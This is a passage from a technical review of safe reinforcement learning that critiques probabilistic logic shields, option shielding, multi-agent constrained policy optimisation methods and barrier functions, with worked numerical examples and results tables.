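The second part is there because the reward part can cancel the shield. It comes from a safety loss, −log P_π+(safe|s), which is zero for a completely safe policy and grows as the policy becomes less safe. Write S for P_π+(safe|s). For a softmax policy, the derivative of log S with respect to the logit of action a is

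π+(a|s) · ( P(safe|s,a)/S − 1 )

In the example, this is +0.215 for braking, −0.159 for accelerating and −0.057 for steering right. Moving in this direction makes the safest action more likely. To maximise return and reduce the safety loss together, training should follow

E[ A · ∇log π+(a|s) + α · ∇log P_π+(safe|s) ]

where the safety coefficient α sets the weight of the second part. Yang and colleagues' printed formula has a minus sign before α. That would be wrong for gradient ascent, because it would make accelerating and steering right more likely. The minus sign belongs to the loss, which training minimises. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) describes the term in this way, as a penalty of −α log P. The experiments also suggest a misprint, since moderate values of α reduced violations.

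The program computes the safety of every available action, so the safety term can lower the probability of a dangerous action that the agent did not take. Yang and colleagues consider this a significant advantage over blocking shields. However, the derivative above contains the factor π+(a|s), so it is small for actions that the shield has already made rare. Suppose a policy gives equal probability to a perfectly safe action and a risky one. The derivative for the risky action's logit is −0.146 if that action has a safety of 0.28, but only −0.010 if its safety is 0.01, and zero if its safety is 0. The safety term therefore teaches the base policy little about the most dangerous actions, and the shield has to stay in place after training.

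The safety term also covers only the current state, so it does not reward an action for leading to safer states later unless the safety program itself accounts for future states. The weight α is fixed, like the penalty factor in P3O, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards and it does not enforce a cost limit d.

### The convergence claim

Yang and colleagues state that PLPG converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect in every state. They argue that every action is then either safe or unsafe, so the safety term vanishes and the update has the form of a standard policy gradient. They then appeal to the policy gradient theorem of Sutton and colleagues (2000).

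Although the argument shows that the update follows the right gradient, following that gradient may not lead to the best policy. Suppose a network cannot tell two successive junctions apart, so it turns left at each with the same probability x. Turning left twice earns 10, turning right twice earns 6, and one turn of each kind earns 0. The expected return is 10x² + 6(1 − x)², and its slope is negative whenever x is below 0.375. From x = 0.3, exact gradient ascent therefore moves towards always turning right, which earns 6, although always turning left would earn 10. If all four routes are safe, even a perfect shield does not change this outcome.

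The claim applies even less to neural PPO, because its clipped updates do not follow the exact policy gradient. Proving global convergence would require extra assumptions, such as the exact gradients and fully flexible policies in the C-TRPO theorem.

The goal changes when safety information is imperfect. The conference version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes it as maximising a linear combination of policy safety and expected return. An optimal policy under this goal may still take unsafe actions if they earn enough reward.

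### Experiments on three domains

Yang and colleagues trained PPO agents on three domains, each in an easier and a harder version. In Stars, the agent collects stars in a 15 by 15 grid and has to avoid stationary fires. In Pacman, the fires move. In Car Racing, the car has to follow a track without driving onto the grass. Every agent trained for 600,000 steps with five random seeds.

The comparison included plain PPO and VSRL, a blocking shield that Hunt and colleagues published in 2021. The shielded agents all had the same safety sensors and rules. Yang and colleagues also trained agents with only the shielded reward gradient or only the safety term. These are the violations with perfect sensors, scaled so that 0 means none and 1 is the top of the range for that task:

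| Task | PPO | Blocking shield | Shielded gradient only | Safety term only | PLPG (both) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Stars 1 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Stars 2 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

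Averaged over the six tasks, PLPG had 57 per cent fewer violations than PPO and 41 per cent fewer than the blocking shield. Yang and colleagues report 50.2 and 25.7 per cent. These seem to be differences between scores on the 0-to-1 scale, not relative reductions, because their percentages for return with perfect sensors exactly match the differences in score. The average return was 0.64 for both PPO and PLPG and 0.60 for the blocking shield.

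PLPG was still far from safe on most tasks. On Pacman 1, a score of 1 means 7,000 violations, so PLPG's 0.65 means the ghost caught the agent about 4,500 times during training. The comparison also favours PLPG somewhat, because Yang and colleagues chose whichever of five α values gave the fewest violations on each task.

Much of the improvement over the blocking shield seems to come from correcting the gradient. With perfect sensors and yes-or-no rules, the agent with only the shielded gradient is PPO with a correctly implemented mask. It earned a higher return than the blocking shield on all six tasks, with an average of 0.73. It also had fewer violations on every task except Stars 1, where both had none.

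#### Noisy sensors

Yang and colleagues repeated the tests with noisy sensors, using neural networks that read the safety facts from images with over 99 per cent accuracy. PLPG uses the networks' probabilities directly, whereas the blocking shield must round them to 0 or 1. The blocking shield's average violations were 0.58 with perfect sensors and 0.55 with noisy ones, and PLPG's were 0.34 and 0.33, so PLPG's lead was about the same with and without noise. These averages do not support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that rounding harms safety even with sensors this accurate.

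Noise did matter without the safety term. On Stars 1, the agent with only the shielded gradient had no violations with perfect sensors and a return of 0.66. With noisy sensors, its violations rose to 0.29 and its return to 0.95. This would be expected if the network learned to cancel the shield, since noisy readings give dangerous actions a safety slightly above 0. Adding the safety term at α = 0.1 cut violations to 0.01 and return to 0.68.

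The averages over all six tasks with noisy sensors show how much α matters:

| α | Average return | Average violations |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A small weight on the safety term achieved almost all of the safety gain while hardly reducing the return. The largest weight made both safety and return worse than having no safety term.

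Yang and colleagues also gave the blocking shield a small probability ε of accepting any action, to see whether random exploration would help it handle noise. With ε chosen for each task, the shield's average violations fell from 0.55 to 0.46, still well above PLPG's 0.33. Larger values of ε generally increased both the return and violations.

#### When the sensors miss the car's speed

In Car Racing, the blocking shield increased average violations to 0.76 with perfect sensors, compared with 0.58 for plain PPO with no shield. The sensors detect grass in front of the car and on either side, but they do not measure the car's speed or grip, so a fast car may slide onto the grass even if the shield blocks every turn towards it.

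The gradient error probably accounts for much of the blocking shield's failure. The agent with only the shielded gradient used the same sensors and rules, yet its violations averaged 0.45. Yang and colleagues conclude that an agent with incomplete sensors must be free to act a little unsafely to learn, but this is at most part of the explanation. The agent with only the safety term did best, at 0.17, perhaps because the network also learned to act more safely in states where the sensors had not yet detected the grass.

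#### An unexplained gain

The safety term should have had no effect with perfect sensors. If every action has a safety of exactly 0 or 1, the shielded policy takes only actions with a safety of 1. Its policy safety is then always 1, so the safety loss and its gradient are zero for any α. As expected, adding the term left violations unchanged on Stars 1 and both Pacman tasks. But it reduced them on Stars 2 and on both Car Racing tasks. The Car Racing violations fell from 0.58 to 0.21 on one task and from 0.32 to 0.17 on the other.

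For Stars 2, the appendix to the conference version of *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* suggests a reason. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and slips to each side with probability 0.05. If the safety program includes these slips, moving up with a fire on the left has a safety of 0.95, so the safety term has something to improve.

This does not explain the result on Car Racing. When there is grass on exactly one side, the program printed in the appendix forbids accelerating and forbids steering towards that side. Its only probabilities are those of the policy and the sensors, and it always permits braking. The drop from 0.58 to 0.21 is much larger than the small apparent gain that choosing the best α for each task could produce by chance. On the three tasks where the term had no effect on violations, adding it changed the return by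 at most 0.07, which gives a rough idea of the variation between runs.

The code may have applied the safety loss to the base policy π instead of π+. That loss is not zero when the rules are strict, and it would teach the network to avoid steering towards grass, with some benefit in nearby states. This explanation would also fit how well the safety term performed on its own, but it remains a guess because it contradicts the printed definition.

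### The cost of looking ahead

An action can be safe now and still make a later crash unavoidable. A ProbLog program can look further ahead if its rules describe how the agent and the dangers may move. In the two-step program for Pacman, the agent takes its chosen action and then stands still, while each ghost may move to any neighbouring cell at both steps. The agent needs sensors for every cell that a ghost could come from, and the circuit grows quickly:

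| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time (seconds) | Return | Violations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | – | – |

Looking two or three steps ahead made the agent safer and more successful. For four steps, Yang and colleagues report only the computation required. If each of 600,000 training steps needed one 27-second evaluation, training would take about 190 days.

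### Shielding whole manoeuvres

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) extends the shield's lookahead without enlarging the ProbLog program. Its method, POS, applies the shield to options, which are fixed behaviours that last for several steps, such as driving to the next junction. Each option has its own rule for choosing actions and a probability β(s) of ending when it reaches state s. A high-level policy Π chooses an option and, when that option ends, chooses the next one.

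The safety of an option is the expected product of the safeties of its actions. Suppose driving straight on to the next junction takes three steps with safeties of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, which gives the option a safety of 0.45. A detour that is safe at every step has a safety of 1. A one-step shield treats the two alike, because the first action of each has a safety of 1. POS reweights Π as Yang and colleagues reweight π. If Π chooses the straight road with probability 0.8 and the detour with probability 0.2, the shielded policy chooses the straight road with probability 0.64.

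#### Learning the safety of an option

Computing the expected product directly would require a model of how the environment responds to each action. Ascari and colleagues use a recursion instead:

P(safe|s,o) = E[ P(safe|s,a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe|s′,o) ) ]

Here o is the option, a is its next action and s′ is the state that follows. If the option ends at s′, only the safety of a counts. If it continues, the safety of a is multiplied by the safety of the remaining steps.

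Repeating this calculation gives the right answer from any initial estimate between 0 and 1. In the three-step example, starting from an estimate of 1 everywhere, the estimates change as follows:

| Round | From the first step | From the second step | From the third step |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

Ascari and colleagues prove that if no option can last longer than N steps, the calculation reaches its unique solution within N rounds. The proof compares the results of starting from two different initial estimates. After k rounds, the results differ by at most the initial difference multiplied by the largest probability, over starting states, that the option is still running after k steps. This probability is zero after N rounds, so the two results are the same.

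In practice, the transition probabilities are unknown, so POS trains a safety critic on observed transitions. For each transition, it computes the expression inside the average, using the ProbLog program for the current action and the critic's estimate for the remaining steps. It then moves the critic's estimate towards the result. Since an option's safety does not depend on how often Π chooses it, the critic can learn from data gathered under any high-level policy. It can therefore train before the policy or alongside it. The convergence theorem covers the exact calculation but not a neural critic that learns from samples.

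#### What the method assumes

The product of safeties is the probability of a safe run only if the safety events at different steps are independent, given the states and actions. They may not be independent when one uncertain fact affects several steps. Suppose a parked van hides a cyclist with probability 0.1, and the option would hit the cyclist if there is one. If the program counts this risk at each of three steps, it gives the option a safety of 0.73 instead of 0.9. The experiments avoided this problem by using correct rules and noise-free sensors.

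POS also needs a suitable set of options from the start, and its shield covers safety only until the current option ends. A vehicle may therefore safely reach a junction from which every road is dangerous. If every option has some chance of being safe, training can still cancel the reweighting, as it can with single actions.

#### Results in a simulated city

Ascari and colleagues tested POS with PPO in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal. About half the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians occupy the shortest route. The larger map also has a military zone that the agent must never enter. On the smaller map, the agent has to repeat its previous action with probability 0.3 at each step, so it cannot always brake or turn in time. Each of the four options takes the agent to the next junction in one direction. The researchers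 trained every method for 500,000 steps with ten random seeds.

Besides POS, only PPO over options without a shield and the same method with a Lagrange multiplier consistently solved the task on the larger map. POS with a critic that learned during training had 87 per cent fewer violations than the unshielded method and 83 per cent fewer than the Lagrange version. PPO with a one-step logic shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Plain PPO without options also failed, so the shield alone does not explain the failure.

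The smaller map is the better test of the shield because all the methods found a nearly optimal policy on it. There, POS with online learning had 75 per cent fewer violations than the one-step shield and 80 per cent fewer than the Lagrangian method. With a pretrained critic, the reductions were 98 and 99 per cent.

The pretraining figures need some caution because pretraining probably moves many violations to an earlier phase. To learn that an option leads into a pedestrian's cell, the critic needs to observe a transition in which the option takes that step. Moving violations earlier is a benefit if the earlier phase takes place in a simulator, but the online figures are a better guide to what would happen if the agent had to learn everything on the road.

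The tasks also made safe behaviour easier to learn. A violation ended the episode and the agent lost its chance of the reward, so the safest behaviour largely coincided with the highest return. In a harder test, the agent could earn more reward by violating a constraint, as a driver saves time by taking a short gap in traffic. Maximising return would then favour a policy that cancels the shield's effect.

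The extra computation was modest. On the larger map, 100,000 steps on a laptop took 100 seconds with plain PPO, 104 with a pretrained critic, 156 with online learning and 182 with the one-step shield. On the smaller map, online learning was the slowest method, at 193 seconds.

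## Expected-cost constraints with several agents

A vehicle can exceed its cost limit without changing its own policy if the vehicles around it learn to drive differently. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021) extended CPO to this setting in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*. Their method, MACPO, updates the agents one after another, and they proved that every agent stays within its limit after every update. They also proposed a PPO-based version, MAPPO-Lagrangian, and built test tasks for both.

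### The constrained Markov game

The game is cooperative, and the agents choose their actions independently. Agent i incurs a cost ci(s, ai) that depends only on the state and the agent's own action, and its cost return Jc,i must stay below its limit di. An agent may have several such costs.

Other agents can therefore affect agent i's cost only through later states. Gu and colleagues give the example of a car that runs a red light. The other cars may be in no danger at that moment, but the disrupted traffic may soon cause hazards. A crash between two cars that pull out together depends on both cars' actions, so the designer has to assign its cost one step later, to a "crashed" state.

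### Dividing the joint advantage

Suppose vehicles A and B meet at a junction and each decides once whether to wait or go. The shared return is 10 if exactly one goes, 4 if both wait and 0 if both go. Each waits with probability 0.5, so the expected return is 6. Averaged over B's choices, the return is 7 if A waits and 5 if A goes, so A's advantage is +1 for waiting and −1 for going. The game is symmetric, so B's advantages are the same.

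If both vehicles act on these figures at once and take a large step, both always wait and the return falls to 4. MACPO avoids this by using an identity from earlier work by Kuba and colleagues:

A(s, a₁, a₂) = A₁(s, a₁) + A₂(s, a₁, a₂)

The left side is the advantage of the joint action. A₁ is the advantage of agent 1's action, averaged over what agent 2 might do, and A₂ is the further gain from agent 2's action given agent 1's action. Each additional agent adds a term of the same kind. The identity holds for any reward function because each term is the difference between two successive averages, and the intermediate averages cancel in the sum.

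Vehicle A now updates first and raises its probability of waiting to 0.7. The expected return is then 0.7 × 10 = 7 if B goes and 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 if B waits, so B learns to go. If B goes with probability 0.7, the expected return is 6.64, compared with 6.16 if both vehicles waited with probability 0.7.

The batch contains only actions from the old policies, so B's update has to correct for A's change by multiplying each recorded joint advantage by A's probability ratio. A third agent's update would multiply by the ratios of both A and B. These products become noisier with more agents, because small changes in the individual ratios multiply.

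### One round with two agents

For the costs, Gu and colleagues' Lemma 4.3 gives this bound:

Jc,i(π′) ≤ Jc,i(π) + Li + νi · Σh KLmax(πh, π′h)

νi = 4γ · max|Ac,i| / (1−γ)²

Li is agent i's own cost surrogate, the average of its probability ratio times its cost advantage, multiplied by 1/(1−γ). KLmax is the largest KL divergence between an agent's old and new policies in any state, and the sum runs over all agents. The proof applies TRPO's original error bound to the joint policy. Because the agents choose their actions independently, the joint divergence in a state is the sum of the individual divergences.

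With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, νi is 4 × 0.99/0.0001 = 39,600. If an agent's cost is 1 below its limit and its own surrogate stays at zero, the constraint allows a KL change of about 2.5×10⁻⁵, summed over all agents. If two vehicles split this equally, each can change a probability of 0.5 to about 0.5025.

Suppose vehicles A and B each have a limit of 5 and a ν of 39,600, and their current costs are 4.0 and 4.5. The algorithm draws a random order in which A goes first.

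A's update must keep B's cost within B's limit. B's slack is 0.5, so A's KL change can be at most 0.5/39,600, or 1.26×10⁻⁵. Within this radius, A maximises its reward surrogate minus a penalty for KL divergence, while keeping the bound on its own cost below 5. Suppose A chooses a policy with a KL change of 1.0×10⁻⁵ that raises its predicted cost by 0.2. The error term adds 0.396 to both vehicles' bounds, so A's cost is now at most 4.596 and B's is at most 4.896.

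B then computes its own radius. To protect A, B's KL change may be at most (5 − 4.596)/39,600, or 1.02×10⁻⁵. B's own limit is tighter, because only 0.104 remains for its surrogate and error term together. If B's new policy leaves its predicted cost unchanged, its KL change may be at most 2.6×10⁻⁶. If A had used its whole radius, B could have made only changes that lowered its own predicted cost. The next round uses a new random order, so B may go first.

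Theorem 4.4 states that if the agents repeat this procedure, the expected return never falls and every agent's cost stays within its limit at every update.

### A gap in the cost bound

The reward half of Theorem 4.4 uses the joint advantage, so it accounts for every agent's actions, but the cost half does not, and Lemma 4.3 is false as stated. A counterexample is a parked vehicle that can only stand still and incurs a cost of 1 when another vehicle hits it. Because it has only one action, that action's advantage is always zero, so Li and νi are both zero. The lemma then implies that the parked vehicle's cost cannot rise, no matter how the other vehicle learns to drive. The procedure therefore places no limit on the other vehicle to protect the parked one.

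The proof's error is to replace the cost advantage of the joint action with that of agent i's own action. Agent i's immediate cost depends only on its own action, but the next state depends on every agent's action. If the other vehicle makes a dangerous manoeuvre 0.0025 more likely at every step, and the manoeuvre adds 1 to the parked vehicle's expected cost, the lemma omits an increase in that cost of about 0.0025 × 100 = 0.25.

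A correct bound needs a surrogate for each pair of agents h and i to estimate how much agent h's update raises agent i's cost. νi must also use the largest advantage over joint actions. Each agent would then have to test its update against every agent's cost limit. Six agents with one cost each would need 36 surrogates.

Even with this repair, the theorem depends on strong premises. The agents must share one reward, since an update that helps one agent could otherwise harm another. The algorithm needs exact advantages and the largest divergence over all states. The starting policy must be feasible. Gu and colleagues' pseudocode allows an infeasible one, but their formula for the first agent's radius can then give a negative number, which no policy satisfies. Every agent must also follow the procedure, because an agent that ignores its radius or is controlled by an attacker can push the others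 over their limits.

### What the practical algorithms leave out

Neural networks make the exact procedure impractical, so MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian both simplify it:

| | Procedure in the proof | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on each agent's change | Largest KL in any state, within a computed radius | Mean KL below a fixed threshold | Clipped ratios |
| Treatment of cost | Surrogate plus error term must meet the limit | Surrogate must meet the limit | Penalty |
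| Allowance for other agents' updates in the cost | Yes | No | No |
| Advantages | Exact | Learned critics | Learned critics |
| Starting policy | Feasible | Any | Any |

In MACPO, the agents take turns running CPO's update, including the line search and recovery step, each with its own gradients. Each agent's reward advantage accounts for the earlier agents' updates by including their new ratios, but its cost surrogate still uses the old joint policy.

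This matters most when several agents influence the same cost. Suppose six agents control one robot whose cost is 1 below the limit, and each finds an update that raises the predicted cost by 1. Each update passes its own test, but together they raise the predicted cost by 6, to 5 over the limit.

The fixed threshold is also far too large for the bound to be useful. Gu and colleagues set it to 0.0065 on their main tasks. Even if that figure limited the largest divergence in any state, the error term for a ν of 39,600 would be 257 per agent, while the cost limits on these tasks ranged from 0.2 to 5.

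MAPPO-Lagrangian subtracts λ times the agent's cost advantage from the reweighted reward advantage and applies PPO's clip. According to the pseudocode, each agent resets λ to zero at the start of its turn and adjusts it during its five passes over the batch. With the listed learning rate of 0.001, a violation of 100 would raise λ to only about 0.005 by the end of the turn, which would hardly affect the policy. The settings also list a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78. If this is the real starting value, the penalty is nearly fixed.

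The abstract claims both guarantees for both methods, but neither practical algorithm satisfies the theorem's assumptions. MAPPO-Lagrangian departs further from the theorem because it does not solve a constrained problem at each update.

### Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo

There was no public benchmark for safe learning with several agents when Gu and colleagues began, so they adapted Multi-Agent MuJoCo, a set of tasks in which several agents each control some of the joints of one simulated robot. In the Ant tasks, a legged robot runs along a corridor and incurs a cost of 1 at each step if it is less than 1.8 metres from a wall or has toppled over. In the HalfCheetah tasks, a two-legged robot incurs a cost when it comes within 9 metres of a moving bomb.

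The agents share one body, so they face the same hazards. The cost depends on the torso's position after all the agents have acted, so it fits the constrained Markov game only if the designer counts it one step later.

Gu and colleagues compared MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian with independent PPO, multi-agent PPO and HAPPO, a version of PPO in which agents update in sequence without a cost limit. They trained each method with five random seeds and divided the robots among two to six agents. The two constrained methods started with unsafe policies and quickly brought their costs within the limits. The other three methods violated the limits heavily. The constrained methods also reduced their costs almost to zero on a task in which two robot arms fit a peg into a hole.

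The safety constraints reduced the reward. HAPPO had the highest reward, or tied for it, on every task. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it earned more than unconstrained multi-agent PPO. Its cost was less stable early in training, which Gu and colleagues attribute to the small number of gradient steps per update.

These results showed in 2021 that several agents could learn to respect cost limits on continuous control tasks. They do not test Theorem 4.4, because the agents began with infeasible policies. Each update also relied on costs estimated from a batch of 16,000 steps, or about 16 episodes, which gave only a rough measure of how close the agents were to the limit.

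### A first-order version

*Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaces MACPO's matrix calculations with the two stages of FOCOPS. In this method, MAFOCOPS, each agent computes its target action probabilities from its own cost advantage and a reward advantage corrected for the agents that have already updated. The temperature is fixed, and the learned multiplier is capped. A state stops contributing to the gradient once the agent's policy there has moved too far. The agent also stops training on the batch when the mean KL divergence exceeds a threshold.

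MAFOCOPS uses a tighter form of the inequality behind Lemma 4.3, which halves ν to 19,800 in the earlier example, but it repeats the mistake about other agents' effects on cost. Zhao and colleagues derive a worst-case violation of ν times the sum of all agents' KL limits, so the bound grows with the number of agents. If the method's KL threshold of 0.0125 applied in every state, the bound for eight agents would allow them to exceed the cost limit by 1,980, about twenty times the largest possible cost when each step costs at most 1.

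In practice, MAFOCOPS improved on MACPO in speed and reward. With eight agents controlling the Ant robot, it processed 115 steps a second, compared with MACPO's 73. Across all the Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo tasks, it was between 9 and 58 per cent faster. It also used less memory on most of them, by at most 13 megabytes.

Zhao and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with five seeds and set the limits at half the cost that ordinary multi-agent methods reached after a million steps. All three constrained methods met the limits, and MAFOCOPS balanced reward and cost best overall. Averaged over four tasks, it earned 84.5 per cent of HAPPO's reward and incurred 9.9 per cent of HAPPO's cost. MAPPO-Lagrangian was so sensitive to its coefficient that Zhao and colleagues chose different values for different kinds of task, while MACPO and MAFOCOPS each used one setting throughout the benchmark.

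### More agents, and more than one cost each

MACPO's networks take an input of fixed size, so a policy trained with three agents cannot run with ten. *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (Du, Gou and Cai, 2025) removes this restriction by using a graph neural network. Its method, SS-MARL, represents agents, obstacles and goals as points in a graph and links each agent to the points it can observe or communicate with. Each agent combines the messages from its neighbours into a summary of fixed length, giving more weight to the important ones. After several rounds of messages, it also has information about agents beyond its range.

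SS-MARL keeps MACPO's constrained update and changes the recovery step, which Gu and colleagues had specified only for agents with a single cost. Let Pj be the amount by which cost j exceeds its limit. The recovery step reduces a weighted sum of the costs, with these weights:

βj = exp(Pj) / Σ exp(Pq) for violated limits, and βj = 0 for the others

If two costs exceed their limits by 2 and 1, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The weights depend on the units of cost. If the designer changes the units so that the excesses become 20 and 10, the smaller excess has almost no effect on the update. A step that lowers the weighted sum may raise one of the costs, so one recovery step may not restore feasibility.

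The main test was a navigation task in which each agent had to reach its own goal without collisions, among as many obstacles as there were agents. Du and colleagues limited the expected number of collisions to 1 per agent in each episode. They compared SS-MARL with recurrent versions of MACPO and multi-agent PPO, which had access to global information, and with InforMARL, a graph-based method that deducts a penalty for collisions from the reward. Their printed costs appear to be team totals, since they describe a cost of 7.00 for nine agents as within the limit. Dividing by the number of agents gives these results over 100 test episodes:

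| Method | 3 agents: collisions each | 3 agents: success | 6 agents: collisions each | 6 agents: success | 9 agents: collisions each | 9 agents: success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SS-MARL | 0.69 | 100% | 0.69 | 93% | 0.78 | 3% |
| InforMARL | 1.31 | 98% | 1.94 | 52% | 1.56 | 0% |
| MACPO | 2.57 | 87% | 3.92 | 0% | 4.24 | 0% |
| Multi-agent PPO | 3.47 | 96% | 2.31 | 6% | 4.23 | 0% |

Success requires every agent to reach its goal, so it becomes harder as the team grows. MACPO's cost ended well above the limit for every team size, unlike on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo. A theorem about every update should hold regardless of the task, so this difference is further evidence that the theorem's guarantee does not carry over to the practical algorithm.

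The SS-MARL and MACPO figures in the table come from versions in which all agents share one network. With separate networks and three agents, SS-MARL had 1.30 collisions per agent, which is above the limit. But the proof that Du and colleagues take from MACPO requires separate policies, because updating a shared network for one agent also changes the policies of all the others. The proof therefore does not apply to the shared-network version, which performed best.

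Du and colleagues also ran a policy trained with three agents on teams of up to 96, without further training. They doubled the episode length to 200 steps to allow for longer journeys. With 96 agents, more than 90 per cent of attempts succeeded, with fewer than five collisions per agent. This is good evidence that navigation skills transfer to larger teams, but the cost limit is not guaranteed to hold there, because training enforced it only among three agents.

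### Dividing a cost that belongs to the whole team

Some costs result from the combined actions of several agents. If three robots push a package into an obstacle, the team has violated its constraint, but the team cost alone is not enough to tell which robot should have pushed differently. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) divides such a cost among the agents according to how strongly each one's action affected it.

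The constraint is written in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements on quantities that change over time. For a rule such as "the package always keeps clear of obstacles", an episode's robustness score is the smallest clearance at any step. A negative score means the episode violated the rule, and the absolute value of the score is the episode's cost.

SafeDiSTL assigns this cost at the steps where the violation reaches a new maximum. If the package overlaps the forbidden zone by 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03 metres at four successive steps, the step costs are 0, 0.02, 0.03 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 0.05. Further violations up to a depth already reached add no cost, so a long violation can have the same total cost as a brief one.

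To divide each charge among the agents, SafeDiSTL differentiates a smooth version of the robustness score through a simulator of the robots' motion. The size of the derivative with respect to an agent's action measures that agent's influence. If the three robots' influences at the third step are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their shares of the 0.03 charge are 0.018, 0.009 and 0.003. SafeDiSTL multiplies these shares by the number of agents, giving costs of 0.054, 0.027 and 0.009, so that the average cost is still 0.03.

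Each agent then runs PPO's clipped update with the advantage A_r − λA_c,i, where A_c,i is computed from agent i's share of the cost. All agents use the same λ, which depends on the team's total cost. How the cost is divided therefore affects which agents have to adapt, but not the measured violation.

Giving every agent the full team cost would produce the correct gradient on average, because each agent's own influence emerges over many samples, but the signal is noisy because it includes the effects of everyone else's actions. Dividing the cost among the agents reduces this noise but makes the gradient a biased estimate of the original one, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. The influence measure also ignores direction, so a robot that pushes the package away from an obstacle can receive as large a share of the cost as one that pushes it closer.

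Zheng and colleagues tested the method with six random seeds on three tasks. In the transport task, three robots pushed a package around one, two or three obstacles. In the navigation task, four agents had to pass through two barriers while staying close enough to communicate. The figures below are the percentages of episodes in which the team reached its goal and met the constraint throughout. The "even split" is SafeDiSTL with equal shares and, for each task, the better of two rules for updating λ.

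| Task | Multi-agent PPO | MACPO | MAPPO-Lagrangian | Even split | SafeDiSTL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transport, one obstacle | 8.8 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 5.6 | 35.6 |
| Transport, two obstacles | 2.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.2 |
| Transport, three obstacles | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 3.5 |
| Navigation | 0.8 | 4.4 | 32.8 | 2.6 | 43.9 |

SafeDiSTL did best on all four and led most clearly on the easiest transport task. With three obstacles, the difference from MAPPO-Lagrangian was smaller than the variation between seeds, and SafeDiSTL met the constraint in only 17.4 per cent of episodes. MACPO never got the package to its goal. With one obstacle, MACPO kept the package clear in 9.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 10.4 per cent for multi-agent PPO, which ignored the constraint.

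The even split is the fairest test of dividing the cost according to influence, because MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian also used a different cost signal and separate networks for each agent. Dividing by influence clearly helped on transport. The navigation result is harder to interpret, because MAPPO-Lagrangian gave every agent the same cost and still reached 32.8 per cent, so equal shares alone cannot explain why the even split reached only 2.6 per cent. A cost applied only to new maximum violations may be too sparse a signal unless it goes to the agents with the most influence.

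In the third task, six agents controlled the flow of traffic from outer districts into a city centre that must not become overcrowded. SafeDiSTL completed 71.4 per cent as many trips as multi-agent PPO, MACPO 47.6 per cent and MAPPO-Lagrangian 42.5 per cent, and all three almost eliminated overcrowding. The even split completed more trips than any of them, 78.6 per cent of multi-agent PPO's total, and also kept overcrowding to about half a per cent of multi-agent PPO's level. On this task, the rule for updating λ mattered far more than how the cost was divided. When Zheng and colleagues changed only that rule in the even split, overcrowding returned to the level of multi-agent PPO.

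SafeDiSTL also needs a differentiable simulator, or enough extra simulation to estimate the derivatives, which is difficult when robots make and break contact with objects. Its only exact result is that the agents' shares add up to the team's cost. The method does not bound that cost after an update.

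## Barrier functions in multi-agent PPO

A limit on average cost allows a team of robots to collide occasionally. Control theory has a stricter requirement that applies at every step. A robot may approach danger, but it must slow its approach as it gets closer. To impose this requirement, a control barrier function h(s) is defined to be zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and a rule limits how far h may fall in one step.

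### The barrier condition

In its simplest form, the rule is

h(s′) ≥ (1 − k) · h(s)

where s′ is the next state and k is a constant between 0 and 1. Each step may use up at most a fraction k of the remaining margin. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions*, prove by induction that h is then at least (1 − k)ᵗ times its starting value after t steps, so a system that starts safe stays safe. From an unsafe start, the same rule brings h back towards zero. Ahmadi and colleagues also claim that every set the system never leaves has such a function. This fails for a robot that moves from inside the set exactly onto its boundary, because the rule never lets a positive h reach zero.

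Suppose two robots, 10 metres apart, approach each other on a line. They must stay at least 2 metres apart, so h, the gap minus 2, starts at 8. With k = 0.25, they may narrow the gap by at most 2 metres in the first step, 1.5 in the second and 1.13 in the third. After ten steps at this maximum rate, they are 2.45 metres apart.

The rule limits the two robots' combined movement. It holds if each takes half of the allowed movement, but if each assumes that the other will stand still and takes all of it, they close the gap twice as fast as the rule allows. At k = 0.6, each would then move 4.8 metres, leaving them 0.4 metres apart.

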